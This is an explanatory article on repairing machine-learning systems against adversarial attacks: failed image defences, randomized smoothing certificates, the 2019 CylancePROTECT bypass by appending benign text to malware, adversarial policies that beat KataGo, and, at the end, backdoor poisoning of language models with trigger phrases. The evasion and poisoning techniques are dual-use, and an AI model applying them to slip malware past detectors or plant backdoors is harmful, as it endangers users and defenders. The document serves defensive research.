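| Ensemble diversity | Combines networks trained to differ | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
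| Mixup inference | Blends the picture with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and fills them in | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a robust detector for each category | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Some of the other defences try to detect attacked images, so robust accuracy is not the right measure for them. One had a reported detection rate of 71.4 percent, which the new attack reduced to 0. The speech defence increased the size of the changes the attacker had to make from 41 units to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

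Adversarial training explains most of the accuracy that remains in the table. The model behind Mixup inference was adversarially trained, and scored 42.5 percent without any blending. In several other cases, adding the new defence to adversarial training gave less protection than adversarial training alone. The adversarially trained network used for ME-Net reaches over 40 percent without ME-Net and 32 percent with it. Training on attacked images only helps if the attacks are strong, and the added defence had weakened the attacks used in training.

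These defences can also take a lot of computation to run. One version of ME-Net takes about a second to process each image, and combining it with adversarial training would have taken about ten years of processor time. Without adversarial training, that version scored 13 percent under attack.

### Why old attacks are a poor test

The ensemble diversity defence shows how much the measured accuracy of an unchanged model can depend on the tester's effort. Its designers had run their main attacks for only 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48 to 26 percent. It fell to 20 percent with 50 steps and 10 percent with 250. Trying three times on each image brought it to 7 percent. They then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered picture and works back towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5 percent, and repeating it a few times lowered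 accuracy to 0.

Any such test can overestimate robustness, and it does so more if the designer keeps adjusting the defence until the known attacks fail, because the defence is then most likely to stop those particular attacks. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to testing a model on data held out from training. They also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas the defender has to show that none does.

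Reusing an adaptive attack from an earlier paper does not solve the problem, because that attack was adapted to a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. RobustBench also uses a fixed set of four attacks, so its robust accuracies are best read as upper estimates. In 2025, researchers tested twelve defences for language models in a similar way and got similar results.

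Some bad tests are easy to recognise. An attack that uses the gradient should do better than random guessing, many small steps should do better than one large one, and an attacker who can change the image without limit should always succeed. In its original evaluation, the error-correcting defence kept nearly 40 percent accuracy against an attacker who could change every colour value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every picture the same plain grey, so no classifier can score much above 10 percent on ten categories. The attack had failed because a series of logarithms and exponentials made the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and used a more stable loss, which brought accuracy below 20 percent even with a much smaller limit on the changes. A few standard refinements lowered it to below 5 percent.

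### Randomized smoothing

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit, so evaluators don't have to choose which of those attacks to test. In this respect it is like the length check that fixes a buffer overflow. Proving such a guarantee directly for a large neural network is very hard. In 2019, exact methods could handle only moderate-sized networks, far smaller than those needed for ImageNet.

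Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed a method that works with a network of any size. It treats the network as a black box and proves something about a vote among its answers:

1. Train the network on images with random noise added, so that it learns to recognise noisy pictures.
2. Make many copies of the image to be classified. To every colour value in every copy, add a random amount drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian noise) with standard deviation *σ*.
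3. Run each copy through the network and take the most common answer.
4. From the vote, calculate a cautious lower bound *p*A on the probability that the network gives the winning answer to a noisy copy, and an upper bound *p*B on the probability of any other answer.
5. Convert the two bounds into a radius *R*. No change to the original image smaller than *R* can alter the winner.

The formula for the last step is:

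*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90 percent of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If there are two classes and *p*A is 0.9, then *p*B is 0.1. With a noise level of 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof starts from the fact that altering the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change abruptly. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among networks that start with 90 percent of the vote, the one that loses the most from such a move separates the two classes with a flat boundary at right angles to it. In this worst case, the winner's share after a move of length *d* is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ converts a position on the curve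 back into a probability. In the example, the share falls to about 61 percent at a distance of 0.5 and reaches 50 percent at 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote alone cannot justify a larger radius.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 lets an attacker change one colour value by the full 255 levels, 100 values by about 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by about 8 levels each. With a radius of 0.64, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 photograph can change each value by less than half a level.

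### What a certificate costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated one. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet and later results from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). Each certified accuracy is for the noise level that works best at that radius, and the clean accuracy is that of the same smoothed model.

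| Radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Clean accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2022 | Clean accuracy, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

Accuracy drops as the radius grows because, under the formula, a larger radius needs more noise or a more lopsided vote, and more noise makes the pictures harder to recognise. By choosing the noise level, a developer decides how much clean accuracy to give up for larger certificates.

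Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, which kept the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1 percent. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. *RRISE* (2026) points out that, at that rate, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. The number of copies is hard to reduce because using fewer lowers the largest radius that can be certified. Even if every copy gets the same answer, certifying a radius of four times the noise level takes roughly 100,000 copies.

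A system can answer much faster if it skips the certificate. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per picture and got 65 percent right. It gave no answer for 12 percent of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1 percent. The fast version gives the smoothed model's answer but doesn't show how large a change that answer would withstand.

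### Borrowing a denoiser

The 2022 results come from cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this idea, which lets a developer use an existing classifier without retraining it. The proof still holds because it applies to any network, including one made of a denoiser followed by a classifier. But the 2020 version needed a specially trained denoiser, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33 percent at a radius of 0.5.

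Carlini and colleagues replaced the special denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model, because this type of image generator learns by removing noise from pictures. The classifier was also ready-made. A diffusion model normally removes noise over many small steps, but they used it only once per copy. This was faster and gave better results than the multi-step process, which tends to add realistic details that were not in the original. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also notes that errors build up over the steps.

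The improvement was largest for small changes, but at a radius of 3 an earlier method had reached 23.4 percent, compared with 13.1 percent in the table. Carlini and colleagues suspect this is because the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is very strong. Smoothing also still lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The classifier alone gets 88.6 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, about 6 points more than the smoothed version with the least noise and nearly 29 points more than the one with the most.

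Certificates probably became slower as well, even though Carlini and colleagues used only 10,000 copies per picture. They report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image when the system handles 32 images at a time. A certificate takes about 8 minutes if this is the time for a whole batch, or about 4 hours if it is the time for each image.

### Cheaper certificates

Much of the work in 2026 tries to reduce this computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise spreads through a simplified version of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times faster certification. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then uses a one-time calibration to turn that network's predictions into radii that hold with high probability.

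*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes a less compute-intensive substitute for the full certificate, but the substitute's guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over many inputs rather than for each one. That may be enough to estimate a system's overall robustness, but it is less useful against an attacker who can choose which inputs to send.

*LipNeXt* (2026) avoids random sampling. It uses networks with a mathematical limit on how fast their outputs can change as the input changes, which makes the guarantee certain, and it extends this approach to models with around a billion parameters. *LipNeXt* argues that smoothing's error rate, though under 0.1 percent, rules it out where security is critical. However, such methods restrict the network's design, and earlier ones often produced smaller radii than smoothing did.

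### What the proof leaves open

A certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same within the radius, but not that the answer is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that picks the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. It would be useless, but at a noise level of 0.5 it would receive a certificate with a radius of about 0.34 for every picture.

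For the same reason, an operator cannot use a certificate to tell whether someone has already tampered with an image. If an attacker pushes a picture well into the wrong category, the wrong answer can also be certified. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certificates can rule out alterations that won't succeed, which narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

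Changes inside the radius can also help an attacker. Cohen and colleagues note that a change slightly smaller than *R* can bring the vote close to a tie. The winner stays the same, but the system may be unable to identify it from a limited number of copies and will often give no answer. This may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a scanner from working.

The larger problem is that the radii are small. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that they are typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice. RobustBench's ImageNet test lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 4 levels. An attacker who uses all of that on a 224 by 224 photograph moves the image by a distance of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. A certificate for a radius of 3 therefore doesn't cover many of the attacks in that test, though the model may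 still resist some of them.

Many practical alterations move the image even further. A sticker that covers 1 percent of the photograph and changes each value under it by 100 levels moves the image by about 15. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can also produce a large distance because every sharp edge moves, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Cullen and colleagues list rotations and shifts among the changes that these certificates are unlikely to cover, and warn that an operator who hears "guaranteed" may see no need for other security measures.

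## The 2019 bypass of the Cylance malware detector

An attacker trying to evade a malware detector can add almost anything to a malicious file as long as the program still runs, whereas most image research allows only small changes. In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed that adding harmless text got most known malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance. The vendor announced a fix three days later, but outsiders could confirm only part of it.

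### How the detector failed

Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, which are patterns found in known malware. CylancePROTECT used a trained model to judge files it had never seen. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how it scored a program:

1. A parser, which is ordinary software, read the file and recorded properties such as its layout and the text it contained.
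2. More code turned these properties into 7,000 numbers, called features.
3. A neural network combined the features into one score, from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless.

A separate list of exceptions could override the score for files that closely resembled certain known programs.

Skylight found that the network gave too much weight to text typical of one popular, legitimate program. Adding that text to a malicious file changed the file's features but not what it did when it ran. One hacking tool's score rose from −852 to 999.

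The ten most common malware programs of May 2019 all passed as harmless after this treatment. Skylight then tried 384 other malicious files, and 340 of them (88.54 percent) passed. Finding the weakness took skilled work on the product's code, but using it did not.

The weakness may have come from an earlier attempt to reduce false positives. The popular program was on the list of exceptions, and Skylight guessed that Cylance had added the list because the main model was making mistakes. It also suspected that Cylance had later retrained the model to accept the listed programs, which would explain why the model treated their text as such strong evidence that a file was safe. SC Media also suggested that the exception was meant to prevent false positives. BlackBerry's public statements do not address this.

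### The dispute over "universal"

Skylight published its findings on 18 July without first telling the vendor (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*), though it withheld some details to prevent abuse, according to SecurityWeek.

BlackBerry (2019) soon confirmed a problem and promised a hotfix within days. On 21 July, it disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal". It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The product also had other protections, such as controls on scripts and on what programs do in memory.

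Skylight called the bypass "universal" because the same simple change worked on almost any malicious program. It also reported that altered malware ran on virtual machines protected by Cylance and that nothing else in the product stopped it. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a method can work on most files without defeating every protection in every configuration.

Skylight and Cylance also disagreed about the bypass's success rate. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives Skylight's figure as about 85 percent and Cylance's as 50 percent. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors deal with vulnerabilities, concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. An attacker with a copy of the product can test altered files in advance and use only those that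 pass, so even the lower rate offers little protection.

### What BlackBerry changed

BlackBerry described three changes. It added checks to the parser to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. It "strengthened" the model to detect when certain features had too much influence. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The parser checks are a mitigation, because they keep manipulated features from reaching a model that would still be vulnerable to them. The other two changes altered the model and its inputs, so they count as patches. Removing a feature reliably stops attackers from exploiting it, but the model also loses whatever the feature contributed to detecting ordinary malware. BlackBerry did not say how many features it removed, how it strengthened the model, or how the changes affected detection and false positives.

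The repair was quick partly because BlackBerry could fix scoring on its own cloud servers first, which it had done by 21 July. The software on customers' computers was due to update automatically over the next few days. CERT/CC dates the patch to 21 July, although BlackBerry's statement suggests that some computers received it later.

In its note of 1 August, CERT/CC expected the patch to block the specific text Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder to find. It did not expect an easy solution to the wider problem, and thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from attacks on face recognition and self-driving cars, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would restrict attackers more than in those cases.

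### What others could verify

In its statement in the CERT/CC note, Cylance described the vulnerability as "fully remediated". On 7 September, seven weeks after publishing its findings, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, a separate product called Cylance SmartAV. Cylance had told Skylight that the enterprise edition was fixed, but Skylight could not check this and asked readers with access to do so.

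The best evidence for the enterprise fix comes from SE Labs, a testing company that BlackBerry asked to examine the updated product. SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight's techniques and some others that attackers might try. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the product's machine-learning features detected every altered file.

The announcement does not give the number of files or the false-positive rate. Without the false-positive rate, a reader cannot tell whether the detector had become better at recognising altered malware or was just flagging more files of every kind. The result is evidence that the fix worked against the known technique, but much weaker evidence that the repaired model would resist adaptive attacks.

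### Why detectors have little accuracy to spare

Most files that a malware detector examines are legitimate, so even a small rise in its false positive rate is disruptive. If a company uses 20,000 different legitimate program files and the rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the detector blocks 200 of them instead of 20, some of which employees may need for their work.

Lower accuracy can also mean missing more malware. Hoffman points out that when a system's task is to detect attackers, trading accuracy for robustness means choosing which threats to defend against. For example, training a detector on disguised malicious network traffic may make it worse at recognising the same traffic undisguised.

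One defence against the kind of attack Skylight used is a monotonic classifier, which counts only signs that a file is malicious. Suppose a malicious program has suspicious features worth 5 points, and the detector blocks anything above 2. In an ordinary classifier, an attacker can add harmless text worth −6 and lower the total to −1. A monotonic classifier ignores the harmless text, so the total stays at 5 and the detector blocks the file.

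The same rule can block legitimate programs. A backup tool may have suspicious features worth 3 points because it reads and encrypts many files, as ransomware does. An ordinary classifier can offset these with evidence that the tool is legitimate, but a monotonic one cannot, so it blocks the tool. Raising the threshold to 4 would let the tool through, along with any malware that scores 3 or 4. Hoffman reports that monotonic classifiers are less accurate overall and that attackers may still find other ways past them. Microsoft's antivirus service used three monotonic classifiers alongside other defences.

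Hoffman also notes that cybersecurity studies make up only a tiny fraction of robustness research. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) have since provided more direct evidence in *EXE-Bench*, which compared 30 Windows malware detectors. They trained every detector on the same collection of files from 2017 or earlier, then tested it on other files from that collection and on files dated 2019 to 2022.

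To measure robustness, they altered malware without breaking it, sometimes by adding material from legitimate programs, much as Skylight had done. An attack could query a detector up to 500 times. The robustness score summarises how much altered malware a detector still catches as the attacker changes more bytes. The detection score, F1, combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect result on either score is 1.

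The table shows some of the results. The times are calculated from the published speed scores.

| Detector | False-positive setting | Detection, files to 2017 | Detection, files from 2019–2022 | Robustness | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, decision trees using features chosen by experts | 1% | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| BBDnn, a neural network reading raw bytes | 1% | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
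| BBDnn, certified by randomly deleting bytes | not fixed | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| MalConv, a neural network reading raw bytes | 1% | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| NGramConv, a neural network reading raw bytes | 1% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| NGramConv, certified by voting on fixed-size pieces | not fixed | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The certified version of NGramConv is more robust but detects ordinary malware less well, which is the expected trade-off. Certifying BBDnn by random deletion lowered its robustness score and made it about 150 times slower. A certificate covers only small changes, but some of these attacks added megabytes.

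The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. Ponte and colleagues could not set the certified detectors to a false-positive rate of 1 percent without interfering with their guarantees. These detectors were also too slow to attack directly, so the tests reused files made to fool other detectors, which may have made the certified detectors look more robust than they are.

EMBER leads the benchmark on both detection and robustness, so it is an exception to a simple trade-off between the two. Ponte and colleagues credit the expert knowledge in its features. But Cylance's detector also used extracted features and was still bypassed, so extracted features alone don't make a detector robust. EMBER's features include statistics about a file's text, while Cylance's compared the text with a long list of known strings, which may have made the detector easier to manipulate.

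Other recent work also suggests that the trade-off varies. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) compares two defences. Adversarial training caught 91.8 percent of malware and let 28.6 percent of attacks succeed. The other defence was 5.7 times as efficient and caught 93.0 percent of malware, but let 34.4 percent of attacks succeed. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) reports that randomly changing groups of features during training and use increased robustness with no loss of baseline accuracy. However, the tests covered random noise and automatically rewritten malware, and left more complex real-world attacks to future work.

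Malware also changes over time. Even EMBER's detection score fell from 0.99 to 0.78 on the later files. In its statement on the fix, BlackBerry called its models "living" and said they need periodic retraining. Each retrained model may rely on new features that attackers can manipulate, so a test of the old version provides little evidence about the new one.

### CERT's note on classifiers in general

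On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published a second note, about neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence such a classifier's input can make it give wrong answers. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, the attack took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

Unlike the Cylance note, the general note lists no vendor, affected product or patch, and CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. CERT/CC recommended adversarial training and testing, which make attacks harder but don't rule them out, along with other layers of security around the model. It also warned that preprocessing the input or hiding the gradient fails against attackers who know about the defence, as the broken image defences had shown.

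Spring and colleagues, three of whom helped write the general note, explain why the note is hard to act on. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor is responsible for repairing it. Gradient descent also has so many uses that its worst-case severity score is 10 out of 10, whatever the risk to a particular product. Advice about a single model can be more useful. For instance, if a printed T-shirt hides people from a camera system, the operator can switch to infrared cameras, and an attacker would then have to produce a pattern of heat.

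Both notes recommend layered defences. For malware, CERT/CC advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Hoffman adds that a detector can run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its behaviour may show that it is malicious even if it looks harmless. Skylight also favoured combining learned models with older methods, but noted a drawback. Vendors had promoted learned detectors partly because they needed few updates and little computing power, and a product that also has to maintain the older methods loses much of that advantage.

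## Retraining a Go program against known attacks

BlackBerry published few figures about its repair, so outsiders could check little of it. Researchers could examine the repairs to KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, much more closely because its code and successive versions are public. They could find an attack that beat one version, wait for the developer to retrain it, and then try to beat the next.

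### Why Go is a clean test

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, or eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

Go avoids several difficulties that complicate the testing of malware detectors. The rules are fixed, a computer can determine who won, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. KataGo produces its own training data by playing against itself, so its developer can generate as many games as the available computers allow. KataGo also plays far better than any human, so its failures are hard to blame on a general lack of skill. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*,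 add that Go has no fundamental trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance, because a perfect player could not be tricked.

To choose a move, KataGo first uses a neural network to identify promising moves and estimate the chance of winning. It then searches through what might follow, running the network again on each new position. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that recent versions are superhuman at just 64 visits.

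### The attacks

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with weak early ones and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, which it could do for any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

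The first attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. The rule is a mitigation, because the network's evaluation of when to pass is still wrong. It had little effect on ordinary play, with the modified program winning about 46 percent of its games against the original. A programmer could write this fix because the correct behaviour was easy to state.

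Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected program and found a different weakness. In this "cyclic" attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training the attacker took 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo, or 10 percent by Tseng and colleagues' later estimate. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo.

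People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's creator David Wu, posting as lightvector, suggested why the network judges large ring-shaped groups to be much safer than they are. It may have learned something like tracing a group in every direction and adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network counts the same liberties and eyes repeatedly. Wu called this explanation an oversimplification. He estimated that such a shortcut works on more than 99.9 percent of the data from natural games, so ordinary training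 does little to correct it.

### Three attempts at a repair

A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might either have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that retraining could remove, or have so many flaws that someone could always train a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences that are relevant to this question.

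The percentages in the table are the attacker's win rates, with KataGo's visits in brackets. A GPU-day is one day of computing on one V100 processor. The GPU-day totals include training the earlier programs that each player was built from.

| Defence | Earlier attack after the fix | Newly trained attack | Defender's training, GPU-days | Attacker's training, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, May 2023 version | 0 of 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096), 17.5% (100,000) | 25,888 | 3,378 |
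| Hand-built positions, May 2024 version | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 41,511 | 3,671 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 28,296 | 7,337 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 563 | 2,632 |

#### Hand-built positions

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This is a mild form of adversarial training that uses difficult positions instead of altered images. By May 2023, the original attack no longer worked. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won nearly half its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring of stones.

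Tseng and colleagues next attacked the version from December 2023. Another variant of the cyclic attack won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits. They also found a new attack, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more. Older versions of KataGo also misjudged such positions, so the retraining probably did not create the flaw.

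Wu added positions from both attacks to the program's training data in February 2024. By May, the cyclic variant's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attack lost all 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Retraining against known attacks took little extra computation because the special positions made up a tiny share of training that was already under way. The May 2024 version was also slightly stronger at ordinary Go than the December version. But after each round of retraining, a new variant of the cyclic attack succeeded.

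#### Repeated rounds

Wu had to wait for someone to find each new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated the exchange, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo:

1. Train KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against the attacker stop improving.
2. Freeze that version and train the attacker further, until it wins most games at a chosen level of search or reaches a limit on computing.
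3. Start again with the new attacker.

Over nine rounds, KataGo quickly learned to beat each new attacker more than 95 percent of the time at 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier attackers, probably because their games stayed in its training data. Retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the nine attackers took 5,114.

The ninth attacker, trained for 1,005 GPU-days after the last repair, still won most of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker from an early version that did not yet use rings, without letting it practise against the intermediate versions of KataGo. After 5 percent as much training as its opponent, it had found another ring attack, which won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

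This defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play by an estimated 107 Elo rating points, and the original version beat the repaired one in 66 percent of games. The repaired version was still superhuman. Go does not require a trade-off between resisting attacks and playing well, so the loss must come from the training. Tseng and colleagues had deliberately used a much larger share of adversarial games than Wu. For simplicity, they had also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training, which may explain part of the loss.

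#### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all appear to use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might therefore evaluate groups of stones by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

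The original attacker won a few games against this program without further training. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand and found this the easiest of the attacks he tried. The attacker's total in the table is larger than the defender's only because the defender, a transformer, had so little training.

One test position shows how specific the error was. On an 11-by-11 board, the program gave White about an 80 percent chance of winning a position that was winning for Black. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent, which was about right.

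The transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network, and weaker when both used the same amount of computing during play. It needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best humans, and with twice as many it won two of three games against professionals.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result from mixing the two types of network. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed design reduced the measured chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent. It also played ordinary Go better than a purely convolutional network of similar depth. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it. Many image defences looked strong until someone did, so the design may make the error less common without removing it.

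### What the network learned

All the rings pose the same problem to a human player. The defender has to capture the small group inside before the attacker captures the ring, and Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can do this virtually every time. After retraining, KataGo could handle the rings it had trained on, but it did not reliably recognise the danger when a ring was a different size or had a different group inside.

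In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the 2024 research, KataGo's developer explained why there are so many variants. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or no eye; the group inside may be alive or dead; and each group may have more or fewer liberties. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but KataGo meets them constantly when it plays itself. Rings are rare in those games, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. Each attacker finds one or two of the resulting flaws and gains little by finding more.

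KataGo did learn more than the exact examples, though. Over the first four rounds of retraining, it steadily improved against an attacker trained on the December 2023 version, which it had never met. That attacker won only 5 percent of games against the final version. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal signals before and after Wu's first retraining and found that a few had changed in much the same way as they do when a ring is broken. This suggests that the retraining affected the relevant part of the calculation. The network seems to have learned a concept broader than its examples but narrower than the one a person learns.

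The same pattern appears outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes retraining a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut an attack's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent, but it also lowered accuracy from about 96 to 94.5 percent, and a retrained attacker found a new weak point.

### More rounds, more search or more variety

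Nine rounds may have been too few. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, since defending against each known attack takes little computing. There is some evidence of progress. The two attackers they trained separately against the final version won only 4 and 5 percent of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97 percent for the original attack on the original program. Several of the nine rounds produced weak attackers, from which KataGo probably learned little. But the ninth attacker beat every version, including those that had withstood their own attackers. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing them, so many more rounds would require a lot of computing without a more efficient way to find attacks.

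More search also helps, but it slows play. Raising KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits reduced the original attack's win rate from 97 to 72 percent. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on high-end home equipment. Search works better against the gift attack because the damage appears within two or three moves. In a cyclic attack, KataGo can make the decisive mistake long before it loses the ring, so the search may not look far enough ahead. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with a large ring.

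KataGo might also do better if it trained against a varied population of opponents, because playing only against itself gives it few chances to meet strategies it would never choose. Tseng and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. They also suggest changing the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. Their own attackers could practise against a frozen copy. An online service could make such changes, but they would not protect copies that people have already downloaded.

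## Removing poisoned data and unwanted knowledge

KataGo mishandled rings because its training games contained so few of them. Other flaws come from material that should not have been in the training data. An attacker may have planted documents that make a language model misbehave whenever its input contains a secret phrase. The model may have learned private details or dangerous technical knowledge from ordinary web pages. The most direct fix is to delete this material and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model this is often too expensive, so developers adjust the finished model instead. The adjusted model may pass its developer's tests, but the unwanted behaviour or knowledge can often return.

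### How few documents it takes

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can plant one by data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents in the training data, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

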